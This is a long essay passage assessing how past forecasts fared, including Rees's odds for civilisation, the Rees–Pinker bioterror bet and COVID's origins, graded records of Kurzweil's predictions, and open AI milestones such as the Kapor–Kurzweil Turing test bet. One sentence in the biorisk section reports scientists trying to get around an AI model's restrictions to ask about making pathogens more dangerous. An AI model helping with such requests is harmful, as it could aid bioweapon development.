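| 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 10% |
| 10 million | 63% |

Civilisation is fairly safe for a century from a thousand such people, but with a million, disaster is almost certain within fifty years. Nobody knows N or p. Rees had good reason to expect N to rise, but a slightly different guess about p would change his even odds to near safety or near-certain disaster.

In his review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, the diplomat Crispin Tickell doubted the book's odds. He had more faith in human ingenuity and good sense, "at least once the problems are recognised". This was also a judgement made without a calculation. Rees later gave a milder warning. In 2018 CSER, the Cambridge research centre he had co-founded, summarised a newspaper interview with him in *Sunday Times interview Martin Rees*. He expected "a bumpy ride" and thought people would be lucky to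 escape some catastrophic setbacks.

### Bostrom's lower bound

A year before Rees's book, Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave a probability for a different kind of disaster. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to limit its potential drastically and permanently. This includes a permanent world dictatorship but not a collapse from which people recovered. He wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this his subjective opinion and gave no time frame.

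Bostrom had two kinds of reasons. The direct ones were the particular disasters he described, above all those that might follow from nanotechnology and superintelligence. The indirect ones, which include the doomsday argument, concerned what people can infer from their own situation. Astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, which might mean that civilisations tend to destroy themselves, though it might equally mean that life rarely begins. Bostrom also warned against taking comfort from humanity's survival so far. Nobody is left to observe a world where everyone died, so all observers will find that their species has survived, however dangerous its past was.

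These considerations make it hard to defend a probability close to zero, but they don't single out 25%. In a later paper, *Existential Risk* (2013), Bostrom wrote that people who had examined the subject typically estimated the total risk for this century at 10–20%, and that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement.

| Author | Disaster | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, cited by Joy | Human extinction | Five centuries | At least 30% |
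| Kurzweil, quoted by Joy | Humanity doesn't make it through | None given | Below 50% |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Extinction or permanent loss of potential | None given | At least 25% |
| Rees, 2003 | End of present civilisation | To 2100 | At least 50% |

Rees gave the highest probability, but for the mildest disaster, so he wasn't necessarily more pessimistic than the others. Moravec's forecast depends on how fast chips improve, so it changes in a predictable way if they improve more slowly than he assumed. None of the probabilities in the table depends on a measured quantity like that.

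### A million casualties by 2020

In 2002 Rees also bet $1,000 that by 2020 a single instance of "bioerror or bioterror" would have killed a million people, according to Hennessy's View's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*, which draws on his book. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* reports that he hoped to lose the bet but thought he would win.

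Nobody took the other side until 2017, when the psychologist Steven Pinker accepted a version of the bet on Long Bets, a website for public predictions. The stake was now $400, and the prediction was that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event" within six months. That period had to start by 31 December 2020, so some of the casualties could come in 2021. "Casualties" is broader than "killed" because it normally includes people who fall seriously ill.

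Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He was thinking of organised terrorists, but also of "individual weirdos" with the mentality of people who write computer viruses. He thought laws were unlikely to stop them, because drug laws hadn't stopped drugs. Mind Matters' *A science wager predicted COVID* quotes him recalling that some better-informed colleagues had thought a catastrophe even more likely than he did.

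Pinker argued that people overestimate the chance of any disaster they can easily imagine. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he added that very few people want to kill at random on a huge scale, and that germs make poor weapons for terrorists because nobody can control where they spread. The history of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo supports him. The cult had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s failed. It killed far more people with sarin, a chemical weapon.

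The writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, reported on the bet in *The Spectator* in December 2024. By his count, COVID-19 had caused at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. This easily passed the threshold, so the outcome depended on where the virus had come from. Rees had won if it had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and lost if people had caught it from an animal with no laboratory involved.

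Pinker explained in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* that he and Rees hadn't written rules for deciding the cause because neither had expected it to be so unclear. They quickly agreed that Rees would win if the virus came from a laboratory, and that the early scientific consensus for an animal origin wasn't convincing enough to settle the bet. In 2022 they adopted a test from the forecasting website Metaculus. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of eleven named public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not.

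This test gave Pinker a large advantage. Agencies rarely publish probabilities, and several on the list had political reasons to say nothing. Ridley, who believes the virus came from a laboratory, checked the list a few weeks before the deadline and found no agency that had taken that position. None is known to have done so before the deadline passed. So Pinker won on the agreed terms, though neither man seems to have announced a formal settlement.

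Pinker expected to win the bet, but he told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, which meant that he probably deserved to lose. Rees also thought a leak was the more likely explanation, but he hoped nobody would find out, because identifying a culprit would worsen relations between the United States and China.

Evidence since the deadline hasn't settled COVID's origin. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence, but it isn't a public health agency and wasn't on the list. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization reported that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. *COVID's origins*, an article by members of the group that the University of Nebraska Medical Center republished, says the group was still waiting for information it had requested.

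Even proof of a leak would support only half of Rees's argument, that an accident in biological research can kill millions. It would be little evidence of the danger from lone individuals with new powers, because the scientists in Wuhan worked at a large, state-funded institute. Such accidents may also be older than the technologies that worried him. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had disappeared twenty years earlier spread around the world again, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

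### Twenty-three years out of ninety-seven

Nobody can score Rees's even odds in 2026. Suppose the danger is the same every year, and that civilisation had exactly a 50% chance of lasting the 97 years from 2003 to 2100. Its chance of lasting the first 23 years was then

0.5^(23/97) ≈ 85%.

An optimist who put the danger for the whole period at only 1% would have given civilisation a 99.8% chance of reaching 2026. Rees also expected it to survive this long, so its survival is only weak evidence against him. Someone who began by finding the two views equally plausible should now give the optimist's view a probability of about 54%. The evidence is even weaker if the danger rises over time, as Rees thought. If the yearly risk starts at zero and climbs steadily, his odds imply a 96% chance of reaching 2026.

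Waiting until 2100 won't help much either. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 in both cases. Rees also gave no test for the end of "present civilisation", so people in 2100 may disagree about whether theirs is the same one.

People can check some steps in the argument sooner. Rees expected that, perhaps within a decade of 2003, some individuals would be able to cause events as deadly as the worst terrorist attacks of the time. No individual has killed thousands of people with a pathogen. The best-known case before his book, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* calls successful biological attacks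 "exceedingly rare". The researcher David Manheim says in the article that one reason is that most people don't want to commit terrorism. According to the article, those who do rarely have the expertise and resources to build and use a biological weapon.

If by 2020 a million people had the ability to cause a catastrophe, the six years since then without one would suggest that each of them has less than about a one in two million chance of using it in a given year. It is at least as likely that far fewer people have the ability. But six years without a catastrophe is only weak evidence of safety, because even with a 10% risk each year, the chance of getting through six years without one would be better than even.

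Access has grown. In 2002 researchers in New York made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and by 2017 a Canadian team had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in a similar way. Both teams were specialists. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* finds that attacks by lone individuals with engineered viruses are very unlikely at present because of technical barriers, especially the difficulty of identifying a virus that could cause an epidemic and the practical skill needed to make one. This counts against Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough, unless "knowledge" includes skills that people usually learn in a laboratory.

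GovAI warns that future AI systems could teach those skills. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued, much as Joy did, that AI could supply the knowledge a malicious person lacks. Mother Jones' *How the author of a bestselling book on biological war feels* (September 2026) described five cases in which foreign scientists had tried to get around the restrictions on Anthropic's AI model to ask about making pathogens more dangerous. The company refused to answer and closed their accounts, but noted that the scientists' motives might have been harmless, since vaccine researchers ask similar questions. The cases show demand for the information, but they don't show that anyone was close to making a weapon.

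The warnings also make the record harder to interpret. Brown and Duguid suggested that Joy's essay, like Thomas Malthus's predictions of mass starvation, could be a "self-unfulfilling" prophecy, because people who hear a warning may act to prevent what it predicts. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA now check orders for dangerous sequences. If these checks have prevented an attack, the record shows only that no attack happened.

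## How accurate were the dated predictions, and were the dates biased?

Nobody can yet say whether Kurzweil was right about the Singularity or Rees about civilisation's chances. Researchers have tried to judge indirectly how far to trust such forecasts, by checking whether the same people were right about smaller things with earlier dates and by looking for patterns in the dates that might point to wishful thinking.

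Kurzweil made most of the predictions used in the first test. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, with predictions on subjects including computer chips, schools, warfare and the arts.

### Kurzweil's 86%

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, from October 2010, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own predictions for 2009. Of the 147 predictions, he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He therefore rated 127, or 86%, as entirely or essentially correct. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* examined an earlier count, in which he had judged 102 of 108 predictions entirely or essentially correct.

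He called a prediction "essentially correct" if it hadn't come true by the end of 2009 but was only a few years away. He thought this was fair because his predictions were for decades, not single years. He later dropped the qualification. AI for Good, a United Nations platform, quotes him as saying that 86% of the 147 predictions "were correct to the year", although by his own count in 2010 no more than 78% were.

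Many of the 115 also count as correct only on a generous reading. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted this as correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore small music players as pins. A reader in 1999 would more likely have imagined computers built into the shirt. He had a better case for his prediction of telephones that translate speech. By his account, none was on sale in June 2009, but by December people could buy translation apps for several kinds of phone.

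### Armstrong's volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted people with no stake in the result to score Kurzweil's predictions. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he first marked ten randomly chosen predictions himself and found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. He then divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to rate them in random order as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide.

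*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports the full results. Of the 531 ratings, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and the volunteers couldn't decide on 11%. The rules gave Kurzweil some leeway by counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. But Armstrong also told the volunteers to ask whether a prediction would have been useful to someone making plans in 1999, which is a harder test than whether it looks impressive in hindsight.

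The gap between 86% and 42% comes mainly from disagreement about what had happened, or about what Kurzweil had meant, rather than from how the two sides treated partial successes. If only complete successes count, Kurzweil gave himself 78% and the volunteers gave him 27%.

This first panel was small and gave each statement only three ratings on average. One volunteer rated all 172 statements and supplied nearly a third of the ratings. A second group, recruited through a website called Youtopia, was harsher, rating 30% of the statements true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong and his co-authors trusted the second group's result less because the experiment wasn't blinded or randomised.

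Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. This time 34 volunteers rated 105 statements, and 24 of them rated every statement, so the result depends much less on any one person. Kurzweil did considerably worse. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 12% of the ratings were "true", 12% "weakly true", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false".

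In *Kurzweil’s predictions’ individual scores*, Armstrong also published the average rating and the spread for each statement. He scored "true" as 1 and "false" as 5, so the standard deviation would be 0 if everyone agreed and 2 if half the volunteers chose each extreme. The average standard deviation was 0.97, a fair amount of disagreement. The volunteers disagreed most about whether students lacking a computer was "rarely an issue" by 2019, which depends partly on which students you have in mind.

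The raters agreed completely on five statements, all about virtual reality or three-dimensional projection, and rated all five false. Kurzweil had expected people to wear displays that made a distant caller seem physically present, and to use equipment that reproduced touch convincingly. The scoring counted his mistake about this one group of technologies several times, so the 105 statements are far from being 105 independent tests of his judgement.

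The verdicts also depended on the exact date of judgement. The volunteers worked in the spring of 2020, but Armstrong asked them to judge the predictions against the world of 2019. Kurzweil had also predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place at a distance. These predictions looked false in 2019, but in many countries they looked true for a few months in 2020, when the pandemic closed schools and offices.

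### How the scorer's rules change the score

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 there would be displays that project images directly onto the eye. In his review he counted this as correct, because some US Army units had used such displays for years and Japanese companies were starting to sell them. He pointed out that he had never said they would be common.

Dan Luu, a software engineer who graded several futurists in 2022, marked a similar prediction about displays in eyeglasses as wrong. He argued that pilots already used head-mounted displays in 1999, so a few specialised uses in 2009 couldn't count as a successful forecast. Both men knew roughly the same facts, but Kurzweil judged whether the literal words had come true, while Luu judged whether the world had changed in the way they suggested.

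Luu's question is more useful to anyone deciding whether to believe the next forecast. But he applied it to a Wikipedia list that condensed Kurzweil's predictions into bullet points. He chose that list because a business partner of Kurzweil's had cited it to support the 86% figure. The list covers predictions from several books, for dates up to 2019. Luu found 59 that he could rate and judged four of them correct, or 7%. When he added three doubtful cases, he got seven out of 62, or 11%.

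Luu counted a prediction joined by "and" as correct only if both parts came true. Kurzweil predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this wrong because genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process modelled on natural selection, had remained a minor technique. But neural networks had come to dominate AI research by then, which few experts expected in 1999. Predicting their rise was probably Kurzweil's most important success as evidence of his judgement about AI, but he received no credit for it under Luu's rules.

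Splitting a prediction into parts can also make its score too high. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements, and a volunteer who discussed the case under *Assessing Kurzweil* had rated the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore got half credit, even though the only surprising claim was wrong.

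Scoring the parts of a prediction separately can give a much higher accuracy than requiring all of them to be right. If each prediction has three parts, and each part independently has a 70% chance of being right, the forecaster's expected score is 70% when the parts are scored separately. It falls to 0.7³, or about 34%, when all three must be right.

| Scorer | Date of the predictions | Number scored | Right or roughly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
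|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, with another 12% partially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu, 2022 | Various, up to 2019 | 59 | 7% | 93% |

Luu also objected that Armstrong's figures are shares of ratings rather than of predictions. He averaged the ratings for each of the 105 statements about 2019 and rounded to the nearest category. Only three came out as "true", so he put Kurzweil's accuracy at about 3%, not 12%.

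Luu was right about what the figures measure, but his alternative is misleading because it mainly shows how rarely the volunteers were unanimous. An average comes out close to 1 only if nearly everybody chose "true", so any disagreement pushes a statement towards the middle of the scale. The same happens at the "false" end, where his method puts just 32 statements (30%), although 52% of the ratings were "false". Another 70 statements fell in between.

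### Was Kurzweil any good?

An accuracy rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Armstrong thought 42% was impressive because many of the statements were specific. He also wrote that even 30% was much better than chance. Several readers asked how anyone could work out what chance would have produced, and he admitted he was relying on a subjective impression.

As a better comparison, one reader suggested asking ordinary people which of a forecaster's new predictions they believe, then seeing ten years later how much better the forecaster did. Another reader remembered writing "agree" or "disagree" beside the predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as a high-school student. We would learn more about Kurzweil's skill from a few hundred such copies than from another panel of judges, since people who already know the outcome find it hard to say what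 was obvious in 1999.

Luu noticed that the predictions he marked correct were mostly safe ones. Kurzweil had predicted, for example, that the world economy wouldn't collapse and that cochlear implants, which help deaf people hear, would be widely used. The number of implants had been rising steadily for years and continued to. Predictions like these don't test the law of accelerating returns, because someone who expected no acceleration would have made them too.

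In 2020 a commenter on Armstrong's first assessment observed that Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but had done much better on software. Computers in 2019 still used silicon chips, where he had expected carbon nanotubes. But speech recognition, automatic captions and translation apps had all become good enough for everyday use, mostly in the last few years before the deadline. Lanier and other critics had expected nearly the opposite, accepting his hardware predictions but doubting those about software.

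Kurzweil's record doesn't support either of two simple corrections to his dates very well, because the software was roughly on time while the virtual reality was nowhere near. Some readers suspected that only his timing was wrong. If he was always ten years early, his predictions for 2019 should look good in 2029, and his forecast of human-level conversation for 2029 would move to 2039. If he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does, counting from 1999, his predictions for 2019 will look good in 2039, and human-level conversation would move to 2059.

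Armstrong and colleagues thought Kurzweil's success rate gave some support to extending trends in computing, but that his self-assessment showed he made poor use of feedback. He believed he was 86% right, which gave him little reason to change his method.

Luu declined to score Kurzweil's prediction about the growth of computing power, the one that matters most for the date of the Singularity. Kurzweil had said that by 2009 a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations a second. Luu thought this was technically true but too loosely defined to rate, because it depends on what counts as a calculation.

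### Karnofsky and Luu on futurists in general

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics often replied that people have always been hopeless at predicting the distant future. Karnofsky tried to find out whether this was true in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022).

Karnofsky paid a small firm, Arb Research, to examine the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, so he couldn't be accused of picking people already known for being right. The researchers searched about a third of the three writers' non-fiction and scored predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. Karnofsky's percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. Luu thought this was too generous, since a near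 miss is still a miss. The last column of the table gives the results with all the doubtful cases counted as failures.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's success rate | Counting doubtful cases as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Luu wrote that counting near misses as failures lowers the scores substantially, but that all three writers still did significantly better than the futurists he himself had graded. He objected more strongly to what the researchers had accepted as predictions. These included claims that something "may well" happen, which can't be wrong, and claims that an existing trend would merely continue.

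Karnofsky acknowledged that the percentages mean little without a look at the predictions themselves. He was impressed by Asimov's 1964 predictions that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their telephone screens. Asimov also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did much worse. He got only one of the 17 predictions that the researchers considered difficult right, and some of his other successes were easy predictions, such as that nobody would invent time travel.

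Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He couldn't score several of them meaningfully because their predictions were too vague, too few or too far in the future. Of those he could score, Kurzweil got 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. He thought they all explained everything with one or two big ideas, often exponential growth, understood the technologies only superficially, and didn't study their own mistakes.

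Luu contrasted them with people who knew a field from the inside. The programmer Steve Yegge published predictions about software in 2004, and Luu judged about half of them right. He was even more impressed by memos that Microsoft's leaders wrote in the 1990s about the future of the internet. But Luu picked these examples from memory and warned that this could bias the comparison. Most of Yegge's predictions also looked only five to ten years ahead, which is much easier than predicting thirty years ahead.

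The two men were partly answering different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether long-range predictions are so unreliable that people should ignore them, and he needed only a modest success rate to show that they aren't. He accepted that past forecasters had been overconfident. In 1967, for example, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published predictions for the year 2000. Later reviewers judged about 45% of them accurate, but one of Karnofsky's colleagues interpreted Kahn and Wiener as having been 90–95% sure. Karnofsky concluded that their predictions were still worth hearing, but that people shouldn't rely on how confident they were.

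Luu's evidence is more useful for judging which methods deserve trust, which was his aim. A reader in 2000 who wanted to know whether the Singularity would come by 2030 had to choose between arguments, and a general success rate of 40% for science-fiction writers wouldn't have helped much. The reader could have made better use of the finding that forecasters who apply one exponential curve to everything usually expect too much too soon.

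### Just in time to be saved

People who predict a wonderful future might also want to live to see it. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that several of her male colleagues expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She collected public predictions of when this would become possible and found that the dates closely matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. The journalist Joel Garreau later made a similar observation.

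In 2007 Kevin Kelly wrote on his blog that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just within the lifetime of the person making them. He named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law. If it holds, the dates reflect the forecasters' ages more than the technology.

The people in this history make the idea look plausible at first.

| Author and year of birth | Written | Predicted date | Years ahead | Age reached in that year |
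|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1916 | 1965 | By 2000 | Up to 35 | Up to 84 |
| Vinge, 1944 | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 | 61 to 86 |
| Moravec, 1948 | 1998 | 2020s | 22 to 31 | 72 to 81 |
| Bostrom, 1973 | 1998 | By 2033 | Up to 35 | Up to 60 |
| Joy, 1954 | 2000 | About 2030 | 30 | 76 |
| Yudkowsky, 1979 | 2001 | 2008 | 7 | 29 |
| Kurzweil, 1948 | 2005 | 2045 | 40 | 97 |

Moravec's dates fit Kelly's law well. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, but he has long expected medicine to extend his life, so he may have hoped to live that long. Joy's date also fits, but the law covers only favourable predictions, and Joy dreaded what he predicted. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's dates don't fit, because both men could expect to live for decades after them. Vinge died in March 2024 at 79, six years before the end of his window.

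Seven famous people can't settle the question. Also, almost anyone in middle age who expects something within thirty years will expect it within their own lifetime, even without wishful thinking, so a fair test has to compare people of different ages. If forecasters choose dates near the end of their own lives, the predicted wait should shrink by roughly one year for each year of age. A thirty-year-old should predict AI in about fifty years and a sixty-year-old in about twenty.

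In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala tested Kelly's law on a much larger collection of predictions. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had searched the internet for predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012 and found 257, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each dated prediction to a single year, the forecaster's median estimate for human-level AI. They compared these years with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no evidence for the law.

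AI Impacts later cleaned up the same collection and found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. Kelly's law implies a strongly negative correlation.

This is good evidence against the law for predictions about AI. It is weaker evidence against what Maes originally noticed, because she looked at predictions of mind uploading. People who hope to upload their own minds need the technology to arrive before they die, so they have much more reason to care about the exact year than people who only expect clever machines.

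### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third of the 95 predictions put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after the date of writing. People writing in the 1960s tended to expect it in the 1980s, and those writing around 2010 tended to expect it around 2030. The pattern was the same for predictions that had already failed and those whose dates had not yet passed.

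The dates varied widely. Even without the few predictions beyond 2100, their standard deviation was 26 years, and they didn't converge over time. If forecasters had been gathering useful evidence about the date, you would expect their estimates to come closer together.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested why forecasters favor predictions twenty years out. Twenty years is near enough to get attention but leaves enough time for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. It may also be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career, which limits the embarrassment of being wrong. Charles Platt had made a similar complaint to Vinge, that AI enthusiasts had been making the same claims for thirty years.

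But a date that keeps moving isn't always a sign of bias. Suppose you think AI depends on an unpredictable discovery that has the same 3.4% chance every year. The chance that it hasn't happened after twenty years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so your median forecast is twenty years from now. If nothing has happened ten years later and you still believe in the same yearly chance, your median forecast is again twenty years away. The predicted date can keep moving like this for your whole life while your view stays consistent.

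At 3.4% a year, the chance of getting from 1950 to 2012 without human-level AI is about 12%. The long wait therefore gave such a forecaster a reason, though not an overwhelming one, to lower the yearly chance. Moravec and Kurzweil also can't use this excuse, because they predicted when rising computer power would reach a fixed level, and that date should get closer as the years pass.

The most widely quoted result from this research turned out to be a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and Armstrong and colleagues repeated this in 2014, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. Many people concluded that AI researchers had no special knowledge of the date. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each person reached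 the prediction. Its "expert authority" category left out experts who used a model and could include amateurs who relied on an expert's opinion. According to Grace, Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, it found that researchers working on general AI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. Futurists were about as optimistic as the general AI researchers, so a collection with many futurists in it will give earlier dates than the AI field as a whole. These differences don't show who was right. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to work on it, so their optimism may have led them to the work rather than come from what they learned doing it.

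AI Impacts also found that predictions from before and after 2000 had similar waiting times, which supports the idea that the predicted date kept moving back, at least up to 2012. The pattern has since weakened. In the group's 2022 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060, a wait of 38 years. In its 2023 survey, the date was 2047, a wait of 24 years.

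The same surveys show how much wording matters, even with thousands of experts. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 when asked about tasks but 2116 when asked about fully automating every occupation, a difference of 69 years for nearly the same event. A bias of a few years towards forecasters' own lifetimes would be small in comparison.

### What a list of dates can't show

Until somebody builds human-level AI, every prediction that it would arrive by a date now past is wrong, while predictions of later dates, such as 2050, can't have failed yet. This would be true even if the forecasters were excellent as a group, because the earliest dates in any reasonable spread pass first. A long list of failed predictions therefore shows that some people were too optimistic, but not that everyone was.

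The people on such lists aren't a random sample either. A researcher who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than one who expects it in two hundred. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and found that the statements gave earlier dates, though the medians differed by less than a decade. Fame also skews the sample, since Vinge and Kurzweil are famous partly because their dates were bold, and people who thought in 1993 that little would happen by 2030 are hard to find now.

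The forecasters also did not work independently. Bostrom took his lower estimate of the brain's computing power from Moravec, and nearly everyone in the circle around 2000 extended the same hardware trend. Several of them arrived at dates in the 2020s and 2030s partly by repeating the same calculation, so their agreement added little evidence. An error in that calculation would have made all of them wrong.

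Even proof of wishful thinking wouldn't refute an argument. If Moravec had chosen the 2020s because he wanted to live to see AI, that motive wouldn't affect whether his estimate of the brain's computing power was correct. Bias matters most where a forecaster has to rely on judgement. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a forecast based on Moore's law still requires someone to judge how much computing power is enough for AI. A preference for dates about twenty years away could bias that judgement, as well as the time allowed for software.

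Armstrong and his co-authors also had a general reason to distrust these judgements. Earlier research had found that experts do well when they face similar problems repeatedly, get quick feedback and can break the problem into parts. Someone predicting the arrival of human-level AI faces the problem once and gets no feedback for decades. Armstrong and his co-authors also distinguished between "grind", where enough money and labour will reliably solve a problem, and "insight", where progress depends on a new idea. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but nobody knows how to estimate when an unsolved problem in mathematics will be solved. Most of the forecasts based on hardware assumed that developing AI was grind.

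A forecaster's credentials aren't a reliable guide to accuracy. In 1955 four leading scientists, including John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, proposed that ten people spend a summer at Dartmouth College working on how to make machines use language and form concepts. They expected a significant advance on at least one such problem. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this would have seemed the most reliable forecast available, because the four scientists had more experience of computing than almost anyone. It was far too optimistic. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, correctly predicted that the field's early successes would be followed by disappointment. But he went too far in suggesting that digital computers might be close to their limits.

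Recent forecasters have erred in the other direction, by underestimating AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range political and economic questions, about several AI tests with clear rules for deciding the outcome. The experts gave an average probability of 8.6% that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so in July 2025. The institute's review that year found that both groups had underestimated progress on the AI tests, the superforecasters by more.

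## Which predictions are still open, and how do they stand?

Four of the best-known dates have not passed: Kurzweil's 2029 for human-level AI, the end of Vinge's window in 2030, Bostrom's 2033 for superhuman AI, and Kurzweil's 2045 for the Singularity. By early October 2026, no machine had clearly fulfilled any of these predictions, but AI was improving so fast that forecasters disagreed by decades about when one would.

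### Vinge's two deadlines

In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the published version of his NASA talk, Vinge predicted only that the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by March 2023. In the body of the paper, he predicted that people would actually create such an intelligence by then, which they did not. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, was far from superhuman in most fields.

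The weaker claim is harder to judge, and nobody can settle whether it met its 2023 deadline until a superhuman machine exists. By most estimates of the brain's computing power, supercomputers had enough raw power by 2023, but "means" could also include knowing what to do with it. If someone builds a superhuman machine in 2029 by giving a network like GPT-4 more data and more chips, people could fairly say that the means existed in 2023. The means didn't exist if the machine takes an idea that nobody had in 2023.

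Vinge's longer window closes at the end of 2030. One of his four routes counts people as superhuman once they work closely enough with computers. A mathematician with a modern AI system can already do things that no mathematician could do alone, but this isn't enough to fulfill the prediction. Vinge made a similar claim in 1993 about a researcher with a workstation and didn't think the event had already happened, so he must have meant something stronger.

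He wrote in his paper that progress would be much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence drove it. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, technology would bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". By this stricter test, he was wrong if the world of 2030 is full of useful AI systems that still need people to direct them.

### Bostrom's first third of the century

Bostrom set the highest standard, since a machine that only matched people in 2033 would not meet his definition of superintelligence. He gave no threshold for "much smarter", and there is no accepted test of general wisdom, which his definition includes. People would probably agree that a machine was superintelligent if it made better discoveries than all the world's universities together, but they could argue for years about one that did brilliant mathematics and gave foolish advice.

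If superhuman AI doesn't arrive by 2033, that will also be only weak evidence against Bostrom's forecast, because in 2008 he put the probability of its arrival by then below 50%. Suppose he meant 40% and a sceptic said 5%. If it arrives in time, Bostrom will have given the outcome eight times the probability the sceptic did. If it doesn't, the sceptic will have given the outcome 95% and Bostrom 60%, a ratio of only about 1.6 to one.

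### A bet with detailed rules

Kurzweil's 2029 date should be the easiest to judge, because he bet on it against Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus. Their wager was the first on Long Bets, the website where Rees and Pinker later made theirs. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor predicts that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. The combined stakes of $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

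Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. Judges exchange typed messages with hidden people and a hidden computer, and the computer passes if they can't reliably tell which it is. Turing didn't specify how long the conversations should last or how expert the judges should be, so Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out detailed rules:

1. A committee of three runs the test. Each man appoints one member, and those two choose the third.
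2. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", who compete against the computer. The judges must not know the foils.
3. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a trial. All four candidates may invent a life history.
4. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
5. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

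Each session has at least three trials, and the last session is in 2029. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of that year.

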